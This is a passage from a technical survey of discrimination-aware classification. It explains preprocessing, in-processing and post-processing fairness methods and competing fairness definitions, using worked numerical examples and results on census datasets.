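In the overview chapter *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) warn that removing discrimination by sex could introduce discrimination by age. A similar problem arises with ethnicity among the ten applicants. The employer accepted five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives, a gap of 58 points. Massaging promotes a native woman and demotes a non-native man, so all six natives now have positive labels and no non-native does. This closes the 40-point gap by sex but widens the gap by ethnicity to 100 points.

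Preferential sampling also raises the ethnic gap to 100 points, and reweighing raises it to 70. The effect is this large only because there are ten people, but it could occur in a dataset of any size. If the borderline men are mostly from a minority, a method that considers only sex will take acceptances from them.

The methods also close the whole gap, including any part with an acceptable explanation. At the fictitious university with two programmes, 12 of the 22 points came from the programmes people chose, yet massaging would change enough labels to remove all 22. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged this limitation, giving the example of a car insurer that refuses more men because more men have had accidents. Local versions of massaging and preferential sampling followed in 2011. They make the correction separately within each programme, or within each value of any other attribute the analyst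 accepts as an explanation, and leave the explained part of the gap.

### How much accuracy must a classifier give up?

Suppose a classifier predicts every label correctly. It then reproduces the gap in the data exactly, and the only way to narrow the gap is to make errors on purpose. Kamiran and Calders proved how many errors this takes at best. If the total number of acceptances must stay the same,

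accuracy lost = 2 × (d_b/d) × (d_w/d) × gap removed

The formula follows from the arithmetic of massaging. Closing the gap takes gap × d_b × d_w / d pairs. Each pair involves two wrong predictions, so doubling the number of pairs and dividing by d gives the errors as a share of all predictions.

The Census Income data contain 16,192 women (33.2%) and 32,650 men (66.8%), and the share with a high income is 19.45 percentage points higher among men. Removing each point of this gap from the classifier's predictions lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.332 × 0.668, or 0.44 points, so removing the whole gap lowers it by about 8.6 points. To do this, the classifier would have to give a positive prediction to about 2,105 women with low incomes and a negative one to the same number of men with high incomes.

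If the total number of positive predictions may change, altering predictions only in the smaller group loses the least accuracy. Closing each point of the gap then lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point equal to that group's share of the records. For Census Income, this means giving positive predictions to about 3,150 more women, which lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. The loss per point is greatest when the groups are equal in size. If the total is fixed, closing each point of the gap between equal groups lowers accuracy by half a point, so closing the 40-point gap among the ten applicants means getting two of the ten labels wrong.

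The formula counts every prediction that differs from its label as an error, even one that corrects a biased refusal. Later researchers used this point to challenge the idea that fairness and accuracy must conflict.

### Why scores make the correction cheaper

Reducing the gap lowers accuracy less when the classifier already makes mistakes. If a prediction has an 86% chance of being right, changing it introduces an error 86% of the time but corrects one 14% of the time. Kamiran and Calders show that if a classifier changes predictions at random within each group and outcome, the accuracy loss in the theorem is multiplied by 2 × accuracy − 1. For a decision tree that is 86% accurate, this factor is 0.72, so removing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.32 points instead of 0.44.

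A classifier that gives scores can narrow the gap with much less loss of accuracy because it need not choose at random which predictions to change. If it accepts a man who has a 55% chance of a high income, that prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong. Rejecting him instead would have a 55% chance of being wrong, so the change adds only a tenth of an error on average. Slightly lowering the cut-off for women and raising it for men changes only cases like this, so the first few points of the gap can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. As the cut-offs move further apart, the changes affect people whose outcomes are more certain, and removing each further point reduces accuracy more.

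Kamiran and Calders confirmed this pattern on the Census Income data for a decision tree, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new person the majority label among the most similar people in the training records. For all three, using scores preserved considerably more accuracy than changing predictions at random. But separate cut-offs require the classifier to know each person's sex when it makes the decision. The researchers wanted to avoid this, so they treated these results as a target for preprocessing to approach.

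### The experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested five corrections: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with two rankers. They combined each correction with five learning algorithms, using the default settings throughout. The datasets were Census Income, Communities and Crimes, and 60,420 records from the Dutch census of 2001.

They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the records into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had served as the test. They corrected only the nine training parts. Testing on corrected records would have shown only that a classifier can reproduce the corrections.

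On Census Income, a classifier that used the seven nearest neighbours had a gap of 17.93%. Deleting sex reduced the gap only slightly. Preferential sampling reduced it to 0.11%, even though the classifier did not use sex at prediction. For a decision tree that could use sex at prediction, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 16.48% to 3.32% and accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Kamiran and colleagues later reported almost the same result for a tree that could not use sex at prediction. Its gap fell from 16.65% to 3.32%, and its accuracy fell from 86.01% to 84.44%.

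Predicting a low income for everyone would already be right 76.3% of the time, so the tree's loss of 1.75 points of accuracy was about 18% of its advantage over that trivial rule. The loss was still far smaller than random changes would have caused. At 0.32 points of accuracy per point of discrimination, removing 13.16 points of discrimination would have lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of gap and accuracy. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, though reweighing kept accuracy high. On the other two datasets, Kamiran and Calders considerably reduced gaps that began at around 40%, with very little loss of accuracy. The 0.11% is the most striking result from the many combinations they tested, so a developer who picked one combination in advance should expect a weaker result.

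### A separate test of massaging

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, tested massaging on the same census data, using half the records for training and half for testing. None of the classifiers below used sex when making predictions.

| Classifier | Gap before and after massaging | Accuracy before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
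|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 17.9% → 6.1% | 85.0% → 83.5% | 19.6% → 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 17.6% → 6.9% | 84.9% → 83.5% | 20.1% → 22.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.9% → 6.8% | 81.4% → 81.5% | 14.4% → 15.4% |

Massaging removed about two-thirds of the gap for the tree, although the training labels had no gap. Comparing gaps can be misleading, because a change in the acceptance rate can shrink a gap by itself. For example, a classifier that accepts nobody or everybody has a gap of zero. In the records, 24.7% of people had a high income, but every classifier accepted a smaller share than that, and naive Bayes accepted the smallest.

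Žliobaitė's solution is to divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the same acceptance rate, which would occur if every man were accepted before any woman. If two-thirds of the people are men and a classifier accepts 19.6% of everyone, the largest possible gap is about 29 points. By this measure, naive Bayes and the tree were closer before massaging than the raw figures suggest, at 51% and 62% of the maximum. After massaging, naive Bayes was clearly worse, at 30% against the tree's 18%, although their raw gaps were similar, at 6.8% and 6.1%.

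Žliobaitė varied the acceptance rate by moving the cut-off. At many rates the correction left some of the gap, and at others it reversed the gap, so that the classifier favoured women. A bank that trains on massaged records and later tightens its lending may therefore have a different gap from the one it measured.

### Which learners pass on the correction

Kamiran and Calders noticed that massaging had more effect on unstable learners such as decision trees, whose results change a lot when a few training records change, than on stable ones such as naive Bayes. To test this, they massaged the census data and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1 to 19 neighbours. Both the remaining gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours.

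Massaging changes the labels of relatively few people. A classifier that uses one neighbour copies that neighbour's label, so it accepts a new applicant whose nearest neighbour is a promoted woman. A classifier that uses 19 neighbours needs at least ten positive labels to accept the applicant, and the unchanged labels around the promoted woman usually outvote hers. Averaging makes a stable learner less sensitive to random errors, but also to deliberate corrections. Kamiran and Calders recommend an unstable learner when a small gap matters most and a stable one when accuracy does.

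The advice is only a rough guide, because the lowest gap they reported for preferential sampling came from a nearest-neighbour classifier with seven neighbours, which is not an especially unstable learner.

### Why balanced records can still produce unequal decisions

Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that preprocessing does not guarantee a classifier free of discrimination. One reason is that the corrections remove the link between group and label but not the link between group and features.

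Suppose a bank has records of 100 applicants from each group. It approved 75% of applicants with high incomes and 25% of those with low incomes, and treated the groups alike at each income level:

| | High income | Low income | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 60 of 80 approved | 5 of 20 approved | 65 |
| Protected group | 15 of 20 approved | 20 of 80 approved | 35 |

In the records, the approval rates of the two groups differ by 30 points. A classifier that uses only income will approve everyone with a high income and nobody else, because only high earners have more than a 50% chance of approval. It therefore approves 80% of the favoured group and 20% of the protected group, a gap of 60 points.

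Reweighing gives approved members of the favoured group a weight of 0.77 and refused members 1.43, and reverses these weights for the protected group. Each group's weighted approval rate is then exactly 50%. But the weighted rate is still 68% for people with high incomes and 32% for people with low incomes, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before and the gap is still 60 points. Massaging changes 15 pairs of labels and leaves approval rates of 70% for high incomes and 30% for low incomes, with the same result.

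The reweighing did reduce the difference between the groups' average predicted chances, from 30 points to 21, but the 50% cut-off hid the improvement. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) identifies this as a general problem. A classifier's probabilities can be independent of the protected attribute while its decisions are not, because the decision rule treats a 51% chance and a 99% chance alike. The paper names a second cause, model bias, which is the difference between the true pattern in the data and the closest pattern the model can represent. A model too simple to fit the corrected records will only partly reproduce the correction.

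A team at Google DeepMind worked out when balancing succeeds. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied corrections that, like reweighing, make the label and the group independent. They mainly wanted models whose accuracy did not depend on how strongly the two were correlated, which is a different goal from equal acceptance rates. Balancing achieves this if two conditions hold:

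- Among people with the same label, the features that genuinely indicate the label have no connection with the group.
- The remaining features reveal only the group and carry no further information about the label.

The bank's records do not meet the first condition. Among approved applicants, 60 of the 65 in the favoured group had high incomes, but only 15 of the 35 in the protected group did.

Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, after adding red or blue noise that was strongly correlated with the answer. They then tested it on images in which colour and answer were unrelated. Balancing the training images raised the lowest accuracy in any group from 38% to 84%. In another version, the colour depended on both the answer and the group, which violates the second condition, and the lowest group accuracy was zero even with balanced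 data. The result for photographs of celebrities was in between. Half of the people not labelled male had blond hair, compared with about 7% of the men. Balancing raised the lowest group accuracy in detecting blond hair from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%.

### Who bears the cost when the labels are right

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighing in simulations where every label was correct. The researchers generated 3,000 datasets for each of six combinations of group sizes and base rates. They then trained six kinds of classifier to predict an illness-like event that affected between 7% and 13.5% of each group. These classifiers could use group membership, unlike the ones Kamiran and Calders preferred.

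With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 points when the smaller or equal-sized group had the higher base rate. The mathematics explains why it did not go further. Logistic regression works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Reweighing shifts every prediction for a group by

log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

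The log-odds for base rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by 0.34, and the shifts remove exactly this much. But among people alike in all other features, the log-odds of the simulated groups differed by 0.7, so about half of the model's group difference remained.

The formula also determines which group changes most. When a group with a base rate of 13.5% makes up a fifth of the population and everyone else has a rate of 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%, much closer to the majority's rate. The minority's predictions therefore move down by 0.26, while the majority's move up by 0.08. In the simulations, the share of the minority's true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy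 changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have concluded that the method worked.

These figures apply when the recorded base rates are accurate. Ionescu and colleagues discuss depression after childbirth, for which women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened. If their cases go unrecorded, the labels understate their base rate, and reweighing would raise their predicted risk, possibly towards its true level. The weights depend only on the recorded labels, so establishing whether a difference in base rates is real requires other evidence.

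## 2009 to 2018: changing the learning algorithm or its decisions

Corrected records do not guarantee equal decisions, so other researchers intervened later. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, and post-processing changes the finished model or its decisions. These methods can often bring the acceptance-rate gap closer to zero, but many of them work with only one kind of classifier, and some need to know each new applicant's protected attribute, S.

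### Correcting rules

The first correction came from rule mining. In their 2009 paper on measuring discrimination, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini lowered the confidence of discriminatory rules before they were applied by CPAR, a classifier made up of association rules. For each new applicant, CPAR finds the rules whose conditions the applicant meets, compares the best few for each outcome, and predicts the outcome with the more accurate rules. In the invented New York example, a threshold of α = 2 means lowering the confidence of the rule about Black applicants from 75% to below 50%, so the rule counts for less against rules that predict a good rating. A rule that mentions only a postcode has no extended lift of its own, so this correction cannot adjust it without the outside information that the redlining theorem requires.

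Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer (2013) changed the training data instead, until no rule inferred from it reached the discrimination threshold α. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* covers two techniques for doing this, rule protection and rule generalisation.

Rule protection lowers a rule's extended lift directly, and there are two ways to do it. The New York lender has 1,000 applicants and refuses 150 of the 200 who are Black and 100 of the 800 others. To bring the extended lift below 2, an analyst can do either of the following:

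- change the recorded race of 101 accepted applicants to Black, which lowers the Black refusal rate to just under 50%
- change the outcome of 126 other applicants from accepted to refused, which raises the overall refusal rate to 37.6%

Neither change gets a refused Black applicant accepted. Extended lift is a ratio, so an analyst can improve it by making other people worse off.

Rule generalisation builds on the test of an employer's excuse. Suppose an employer rejects 70 of 100 women and says the reason is that they cannot drive a truck. Of these 100 women, 91 cannot drive one, and the employer rejects 60% of all people who cannot. At p = 0.9 the excuse fails, because 0.9 × 70% is 63%, which is more than 60%. Changing four rejections to acceptances among the women who can drive a truck lowers the women's rejection rate to 66%, and the excuse then holds, because 0.9 × 66% is 59.4%. The technique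 therefore helps people in the protected group whom the excuse never covered.

For redlining rules, the analyst makes similar changes until the lower bound from the redlining theorem falls below α. The thesis reports that the techniques removed direct and indirect discrimination from the Census Income and German credit data while preserving data quality. However, the main tests on the German data covered only rules with a support of at least 5%, or 50 people. The most extreme rules in those data concerned two or three people, so these tests would have left them out.

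### Three versions of naive Bayes

In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) adapted naive Bayes, a classifier that starts with the odds of acceptance and multiplies them by one factor for each feature, in three ways. The first changes the probability of a positive decision. The second trains one model for each group and then balances the two models. The third adds a hidden variable for the unbiased label.

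The balancing works by trial and error. Kamishima and colleagues describe the loop:

1. Classify everyone in the training records and measure the gap.
2. If the classifier accepts fewer people than the records do, shift a small part of the women's count from refused to accepted.
3. Otherwise, shift a small part of the men's count from accepted to refused.
4. Recalculate the gap, and stop when it reaches zero.

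Balancing changes only the starting odds. Suppose 20% of women were accepted, which gives odds of 1 to 4, and an applicant's features are three times as common among accepted women as among refused ones. Her odds are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, so the classifier refuses her. If balancing raises the acceptance rate to 30%, the starting odds become 3 to 7 and hers become 9 to 7, or a 56% chance, so the classifier accepts her.

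The hidden-label version treats the recorded outcome as a distorted copy of the decision a fair process would have produced. Nobody observes the fair label, so the algorithm uses expectation maximisation, which estimates how likely each person is to have a positive fair label, refits the model to these estimates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This version is the most ambitious of the three ideas because it tries to infer who suffered discrimination. But it assumes that the fair labels are unrelated to S, which the records cannot confirm. If the groups' true base rates differ, the algorithm will wrongly treat the difference as label bias.

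The two-model version performed best. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) retested it on 16,281 of the Census Income records, in which the gap between men and women was about 19 points. Ordinary naive Bayes widened the gap to 33.2 points, and removing sex from the data still left a gap of 26.7 points. The two-model version reduced the gap to −0.2 points, while accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.3%.

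Accuracy fell only slightly, partly because the original classifier was poor. In a later test by Kamishima and colleagues, naive Bayes without the sex attribute predicted a high income for 32% of people, although only 23.5% had one. Balancing reduced the share to 23.4% and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 82.5%. In the Dutch census, where naive Bayes had been much closer to the true share, balancing lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

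### Decision trees that avoid sorting by sex

A decision tree learner repeatedly splits the training records, each time choosing the question that best separates positive labels from negative ones. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) changed this criterion to penalize questions that also separate the protected group from everyone else.

The ten job applicants from the preprocessing example show how this works. One measure of how mixed a set of people is, the Gini impurity, is

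1 − (share accepted)² − (share refused)²

It is 0 when everyone has the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly divided. With six acceptances and four refusals, the applicants start at 0.48. The same formula applied to sex starts at 0.5. For each question, the table shows how much the average impurity falls after the split:

| Question | Fall for the label | Fall for sex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
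| Is the job in education? | 0.309 | 0.214 | 0.094 |
| Is it a board job? | 0.213 | 0.083 | 0.130 |
| Is the applicant a native? | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |
| Does the applicant have a university degree? | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |

An ordinary decision tree splits first on whether the job is in education, because all three applicants for education jobs were refused. All three were also women. Subtracting each split's information about sex from its score leaves ethnicity and degree tied for first.

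Suppose the tree splits on ethnicity and then splits the non-natives by education. It accepts all six natives and the one non-native with a high school diploma, and refuses the three non-natives with university degrees. It gets nine of the ten labels right, and the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is 20 points. A tree that splits only on education also gets nine right, but its gap is 60 points.

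The advantage disappears if the trees keep growing, because any tree that fits all ten labels reproduces their 40-point gap, whichever question comes first. This may explain why Kamiran and colleagues reported in their overview chapter that the new splitting rule did not significantly reduce discrimination by itself on the Census Income data. They called the result surprising and did not explain it.

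Their second technique, leaf relabelling, was more successful. A leaf is one of the final groups into which a tree sorts people, and everyone in it gets the same decision. For each leaf, the analyst calculates what reversing the decision would do to the accuracy and the gap:

| Leaf | Members | Decision | Accuracy lost if reversed | Gap removed if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 3 men, 3 women | Accept | 40 points | 0 points |
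| Non-natives with a high school diploma | 1 man | Accept | 10 points | 20 points |
| Non-natives with a university degree | 1 man, 2 women | Refuse | 30 points | 20 points |

Refusing the man with the high school diploma closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. It also makes the tree accept every native and refuse every non-native, the same side effect that massaging had on these applicants.

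In a larger tree, the analyst has to find the set of leaves that removes enough of the gap while losing the least accuracy. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items with different weights and values to fit a limit. No known method solves every large case quickly, so Kamiran and colleagues start with the leaf that removes the most discrimination per point of accuracy lost. This shortcut can lose more accuracy than necessary. Suppose the gap must fall by ten points, and one leaf removes six points but loses 1.2 points of accuracy, while another removes ten but loses 2.5. An analyst using the shortcut would choose the first leaf and then still need the second, losing 3.7 points of accuracy in total, when the second alone would have been enough.

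On the Census Income data, relabelling reduced the gap from 16.65% to zero while keeping accuracy reasonably high, and the tree did not use sex when making predictions. Finding the best fair tree from scratch is much harder because the gap depends on all the leaves together. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović note that earlier algorithms for this task often took several hours even on small datasets.

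### A penalty for information about S

Logistic regression has no leaves to relabel. It gives each feature a weight and chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. In 2012 Kamishima and colleagues added a penalty, the prejudice remover, for predictions that carry information about S. The algorithm minimises

−L + η × R + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the labels. The last term is a standard guard against overfitting. R is the prejudice remover, and η sets its strength. R adds up, over every person i and both outcomes y,

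P(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) × ln[P(y | sᵢ) / P(y)]

where xᵢ and sᵢ are the person's features and group, P(y | sᵢ) is the average predicted probability of the outcome in that group, and P(y) is the average for everyone. If the two averages are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. Divided by the number of people, R is the mutual information between the prediction and S, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other.

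For two groups of equal size with acceptance rates of 80% and 40%, the mutual information is 0.086. At 65% and 55%, it is 0.005. Reducing the gap to a quarter of its size reduces the penalty to about a sixteenth, so removing the last few percentage points of the gap takes a very large η.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on the same census records as the two-model naive Bayes:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
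|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 18.4 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 points |

The last row is much less impressive than it looks, because its predictions are barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. In a later experiment by the same researchers with η = 30, the prejudice remover predicted a high income for only 5% of people, and a rate that low keeps the gap small by itself.

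The researchers still saw an advantage for the prejudice remover over two-model naive Bayes, which raises the starting odds of everyone in the protected group equally. The prejudice remover can change each feature's weight, so it can account for differences in people's ability to repay. They illustrated this with artificial data containing two equally useful features, one unrelated to S and one that was two units higher in one group. Both features had weights of about 11 without the penalty, but with η = 150 the weights were about 55 and −53.

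Kamishima and colleagues interpreted this as the method tending to ignore the feature that depends on S, but a weight of −53 is far from zero, which suggests something else. The two features were identical apart from the shift between the groups. Subtracting one from the other, with a separate constant for each group, cancels the shift and leaves a small part of the information they share. Before the correction, one group needed a value of about 0.5 on the shared part to get a positive prediction, and the other needed about −0.5. Afterwards, both needed about 0.25. The model could do this only because it had separate weights for each group, so it needs S at prediction.

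The penalty also acts on probabilities rather than decisions. When Kamishima and colleagues revised it to count decisions, the gap in the census data fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, and accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.8%. In the Dutch data, the gap fell from 16.1 points to 0.1, but accuracy fell from 79.0% to 71.6%. The revised penalty is harder to minimise because a small change in the weights usually changes no decisions, and so gives the algorithm no information about which way to adjust the weights.

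### Changing the uncertain decisions

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012), in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification*, proposed a method they called reject-option classification, which leaves the trained model alone and changes only its least certain decisions. The analyst chooses a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1. The classifier then accepts members of the protected group who score at least 1 − τ and members of the favoured group who score at least τ. Decisions for scores outside the range from 1 − τ to τ stay the same.

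For the ten job applicants, τ = 0.7 gives cut-offs of 30% for women and 70% for men. The woman who scored 40% is now accepted and the man who scored 69% is refused, which reduces the gap to zero. Massaging changed only the training labels of these same two people.

An employer would choose these two cut-offs if it treated some mistakes as more serious than others. With τ = 0.7, wrongly refusing a woman counts 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as wrongly accepting one. For men, wrongly accepting counts 2.3 times as much as wrongly refusing. Changing the starting odds in naive Bayes has the same effect as moving the cut-off, so the two methods are closely related.

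Kamishima and colleagues generalised the method to allow asymmetrical cut-offs and to work with any classifier that produces a numerical score. Applied to logistic regression on the census data, it reduced the gap from 17.2 points to zero, while accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.0%. When they also kept the share of positive predictions at the 23.5% found in the records, accuracy was 83.3%. The AIF360 toolkit searches for cut-offs automatically, by default for ones that keep the gap within five points in either direction.

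This is probably the simplest method in the section. It requires no retraining, and the analyst can see exactly whose decision changed. For the same reason, it is openly unequal treatment. A man and a woman who both score 50% receive different decisions because of their sex.

### What each method needs

All these methods need S in the records used to make the correction. They differ in whether they also need it for each new applicant:

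| Method | Works with | S used at prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| CPAR correction | Rule-based classifiers | Yes, where a rule names the protected group |
| Rule protection and generalisation | Any classifier, since they change the data | Not required |
| Two-model naive Bayes | Naive Bayes | Yes |
| New splits and leaf relabelling | Decision trees | Not required |
| Prejudice remover | Classifiers that model probabilities directly | Yes, in the tested version |
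| Reject option | Any classifier with a suitable score | Yes |

None of these methods suited a bank that wanted to control the gap directly, choose its own type of classifier and keep S out of its decisions.

### From a constraint to a series of weights

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that keeps the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions within a limit the analyst sets. It trains an ordinary classifier repeatedly, changing the weights on the records each time. The method needs the sensitive attribute, S, for training but not for prediction. It can also enforce other constraints, such as equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

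The method works like a game between two players. One player, the learner, chooses a classifier. The other, which might be called the auditor, sets a charge for each acceptance in a group. For demographic parity, the game goes as follows:

1. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total of errors and charges.
2. The auditor compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. It raises the charge for a group that is above the overall rate by more than the limit allows, and lowers it for a group that is too far below.
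3. The players repeat these steps until neither could gain much by changing strategy.
4. The final classifier is a mixture of all the ones the learner trained. For each applicant, it picks one of them at random and uses its decision.

With two groups, the adjustments to the penalty for accepting someone balance out across the population. The census data has about twice as many men as women, so adding 0.1 for each man accepted means subtracting 0.2 for each woman accepted. An error normally has a penalty of 1. After the adjustment, wrongly accepting a man has a penalty of 1.1, and wrongly refusing him adds 0.9 compared with accepting him. For a woman, the figures are 0.8 and 1.2. The learner can therefore treat the adjustments as weights on the training records, which many standard algorithms accept. Reweighing calculates its weights once from the labels, whereas this method bases them on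 the previous classifiers' decisions.

The difference matters for the bank whose records contained only income, where reweighing left the 60-point gap unchanged. In the game, the learner also begins by approving only people with high incomes, which is right 75% of the time. The auditor then adds a penalty of δ for approving a member of the favoured group and subtracts δ for approving a member of the protected group. Because 80% of high earners belong to the favoured group, approving a high earner adds an average of 0.8δ − 0.2δ, or 0.6δ, to the learner's penalty. Approving a low earner subtracts an average of 0.6δ.

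The learner's choice doesn't change until δ reaches about 0.83. Beyond that point, its best option is to approve only people with low incomes. This classifier has a gap of 60 points in the other direction and is right only 25% of the time. The auditor lowers the charge again, and the learner goes back to approving high earners. An equal mixture of the two classifiers has no gap but is right only 50% of the time.

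Income is the only feature, and any use of it separates the groups, so no classifier limited to income, however it is trained, can be more accurate without a gap. If the bank accepted a gap of 20 points, a mixture of two parts first classifier to one part second would be right 58% of the time. If the bank could use each applicant's group membership, it could close the gap and be right 60% of the time. Keeping S out of the decision can therefore reduce accuracy considerably.

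Predicting without S also affects individuals, because the classifier can apply the charges only through the other features. In the census example, the break-even score for acceptance would be 55% for men and 40% for women if the classifier used each person's sex. Without it, the break-even score is about 53.5% for people whose features match training records that are 90% male, and 43% for those whose matching records are 20% male. A woman in a mostly male occupation may therefore need a higher score than a man in a mostly female one. Critics of training with S and predicting without it later took up this consequence.

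Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture of classifiers is nearly as accurate as the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraint. The gap in accuracy shrinks as the number of records grows, but the error in meeting the constraint depends on the size of each group, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. Because the classifier is chosen at random, two identical applicants can also receive different decisions, which automated scoring was supposed to prevent. An analyst can instead try a range of penalties for violating the constraint and keep the best single classifier. This is easy with two groups, but demographic parity with four groups requires varying three penalties, which the researchers thought would take too much computation.

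They tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets: Census Income, the Dutch census, US bar examination results, and records used to predict reoffending. It generally matched or beat massaging, reweighing and a post-processing method that adjusts scores by group. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Massaging often gave results that another classifier could beat on both accuracy and fairness. Post-processing removed the gap but sometimes made more errors than the new method at a similar gap. Most methods reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose noticeably in the Dutch data.

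The researchers gave every classifier S as a feature to make the comparison fair to post-processing, which requires S. The results therefore do not show how well the method performs when S is unavailable at prediction, even though the researchers claimed that not needing S was one of its main advantages.

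## 2011 to 2017: competing definitions of fairness

Nearly all the corrections described so far aim to shrink the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity or statistical parity. From 2011, computer scientists outside data mining began to ask whether this was the right goal, and they proposed several others. In 2016 a dispute about a program that scores criminal defendants showed that some of these goals conflict, and researchers soon proved that the conflict is almost always unavoidable.

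### How equal rates can hide unfair treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave three examples in which an organisation achieves demographic parity and still treats people badly. In one, an employer interviews minority applicants at the same rate as everyone else but deliberately picks weak ones, then cites their failure as a reason not to hire from that group. In another, an advertiser shows an offer to equal shares of two groups but selects people in one group who are very unlikely to want it.

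The remaining example requires no bad intent. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in a second community it is the other way round. An employer who knows only the second community and recruits people with a background in finance will get its best students and the first community's weaker ones. The employer may recruit equal numbers from each community and still overlook the first community's strongest candidates. Deleting S would not prevent this mistake, because it comes from ignoring group membership.

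### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different principle, now known as individual fairness, under which people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To make this exact, they let a classifier M assign each person x a probability for each outcome, written M(x). A function d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

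D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

Suppose that the distance between two loan applicants is the difference between their credit scores divided by 100. Applicants with scores of 600 and 610 are then 0.1 apart. If the lender approves the second with a probability of 70%, it must approve the first with a probability of at least 60%. An ordinary cut-off at 605 breaks the condition because it gives the first applicant a 0% chance and the second 100%. To meet the condition, the lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually over a range of at least 100 points and decide at random whether to approve each applicant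 in that range. Two applicants with almost the same score could therefore still get different decisions.

The lender can choose the most profitable classifier that satisfies the condition. Finding it is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. However, the program needs a constraint for every pair of people, or about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 applicants.

Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates across groups. In an example based on one by Dwork and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 people belong to the protected group, and 90 people in that group and 90 people outside it have poor credit. The distance function puts people with good credit far from people with poor credit, so individual fairness allows a lender to show a worse offer to everyone with poor credit. The lender then shows that offer to 90% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else.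 A lender that wanted to avoid the protected group could make the worse offer insulting, which would drive away 90% of that group but only 10% of its other customers.

For such cases the researchers suggested "fair affirmative action", which requires equal rates between groups and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group. An algorithm matches members of the protected group to people outside it, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible, and treats each member like the people they were matched with.

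### Who decides who is similar?

This definition of fairness depends on a distance function that someone has to supply. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the function or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admitted that one of the hardest parts of their framework was justifying the assumption that such a function would be available.

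Analysts who apply situation testing to past decisions have the same difficulty when they decide whether to match people by postcode. Using a credit score as the distance function would be convenient, but it would carry over any bias in the score. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) objected that the framework to some extent turns fair classification into the problem of finding a fair distance function. It also pointed out that the framework covers a fixed set of people and has no procedure for new ones.

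Later work tried to use only partial knowledge of the distances. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relies on a sample of distances, which someone must still provide. Because a sample cannot guarantee the condition for every pair of people, the paper looks for a weaker guarantee that can still be proved.

### Representations that hide S

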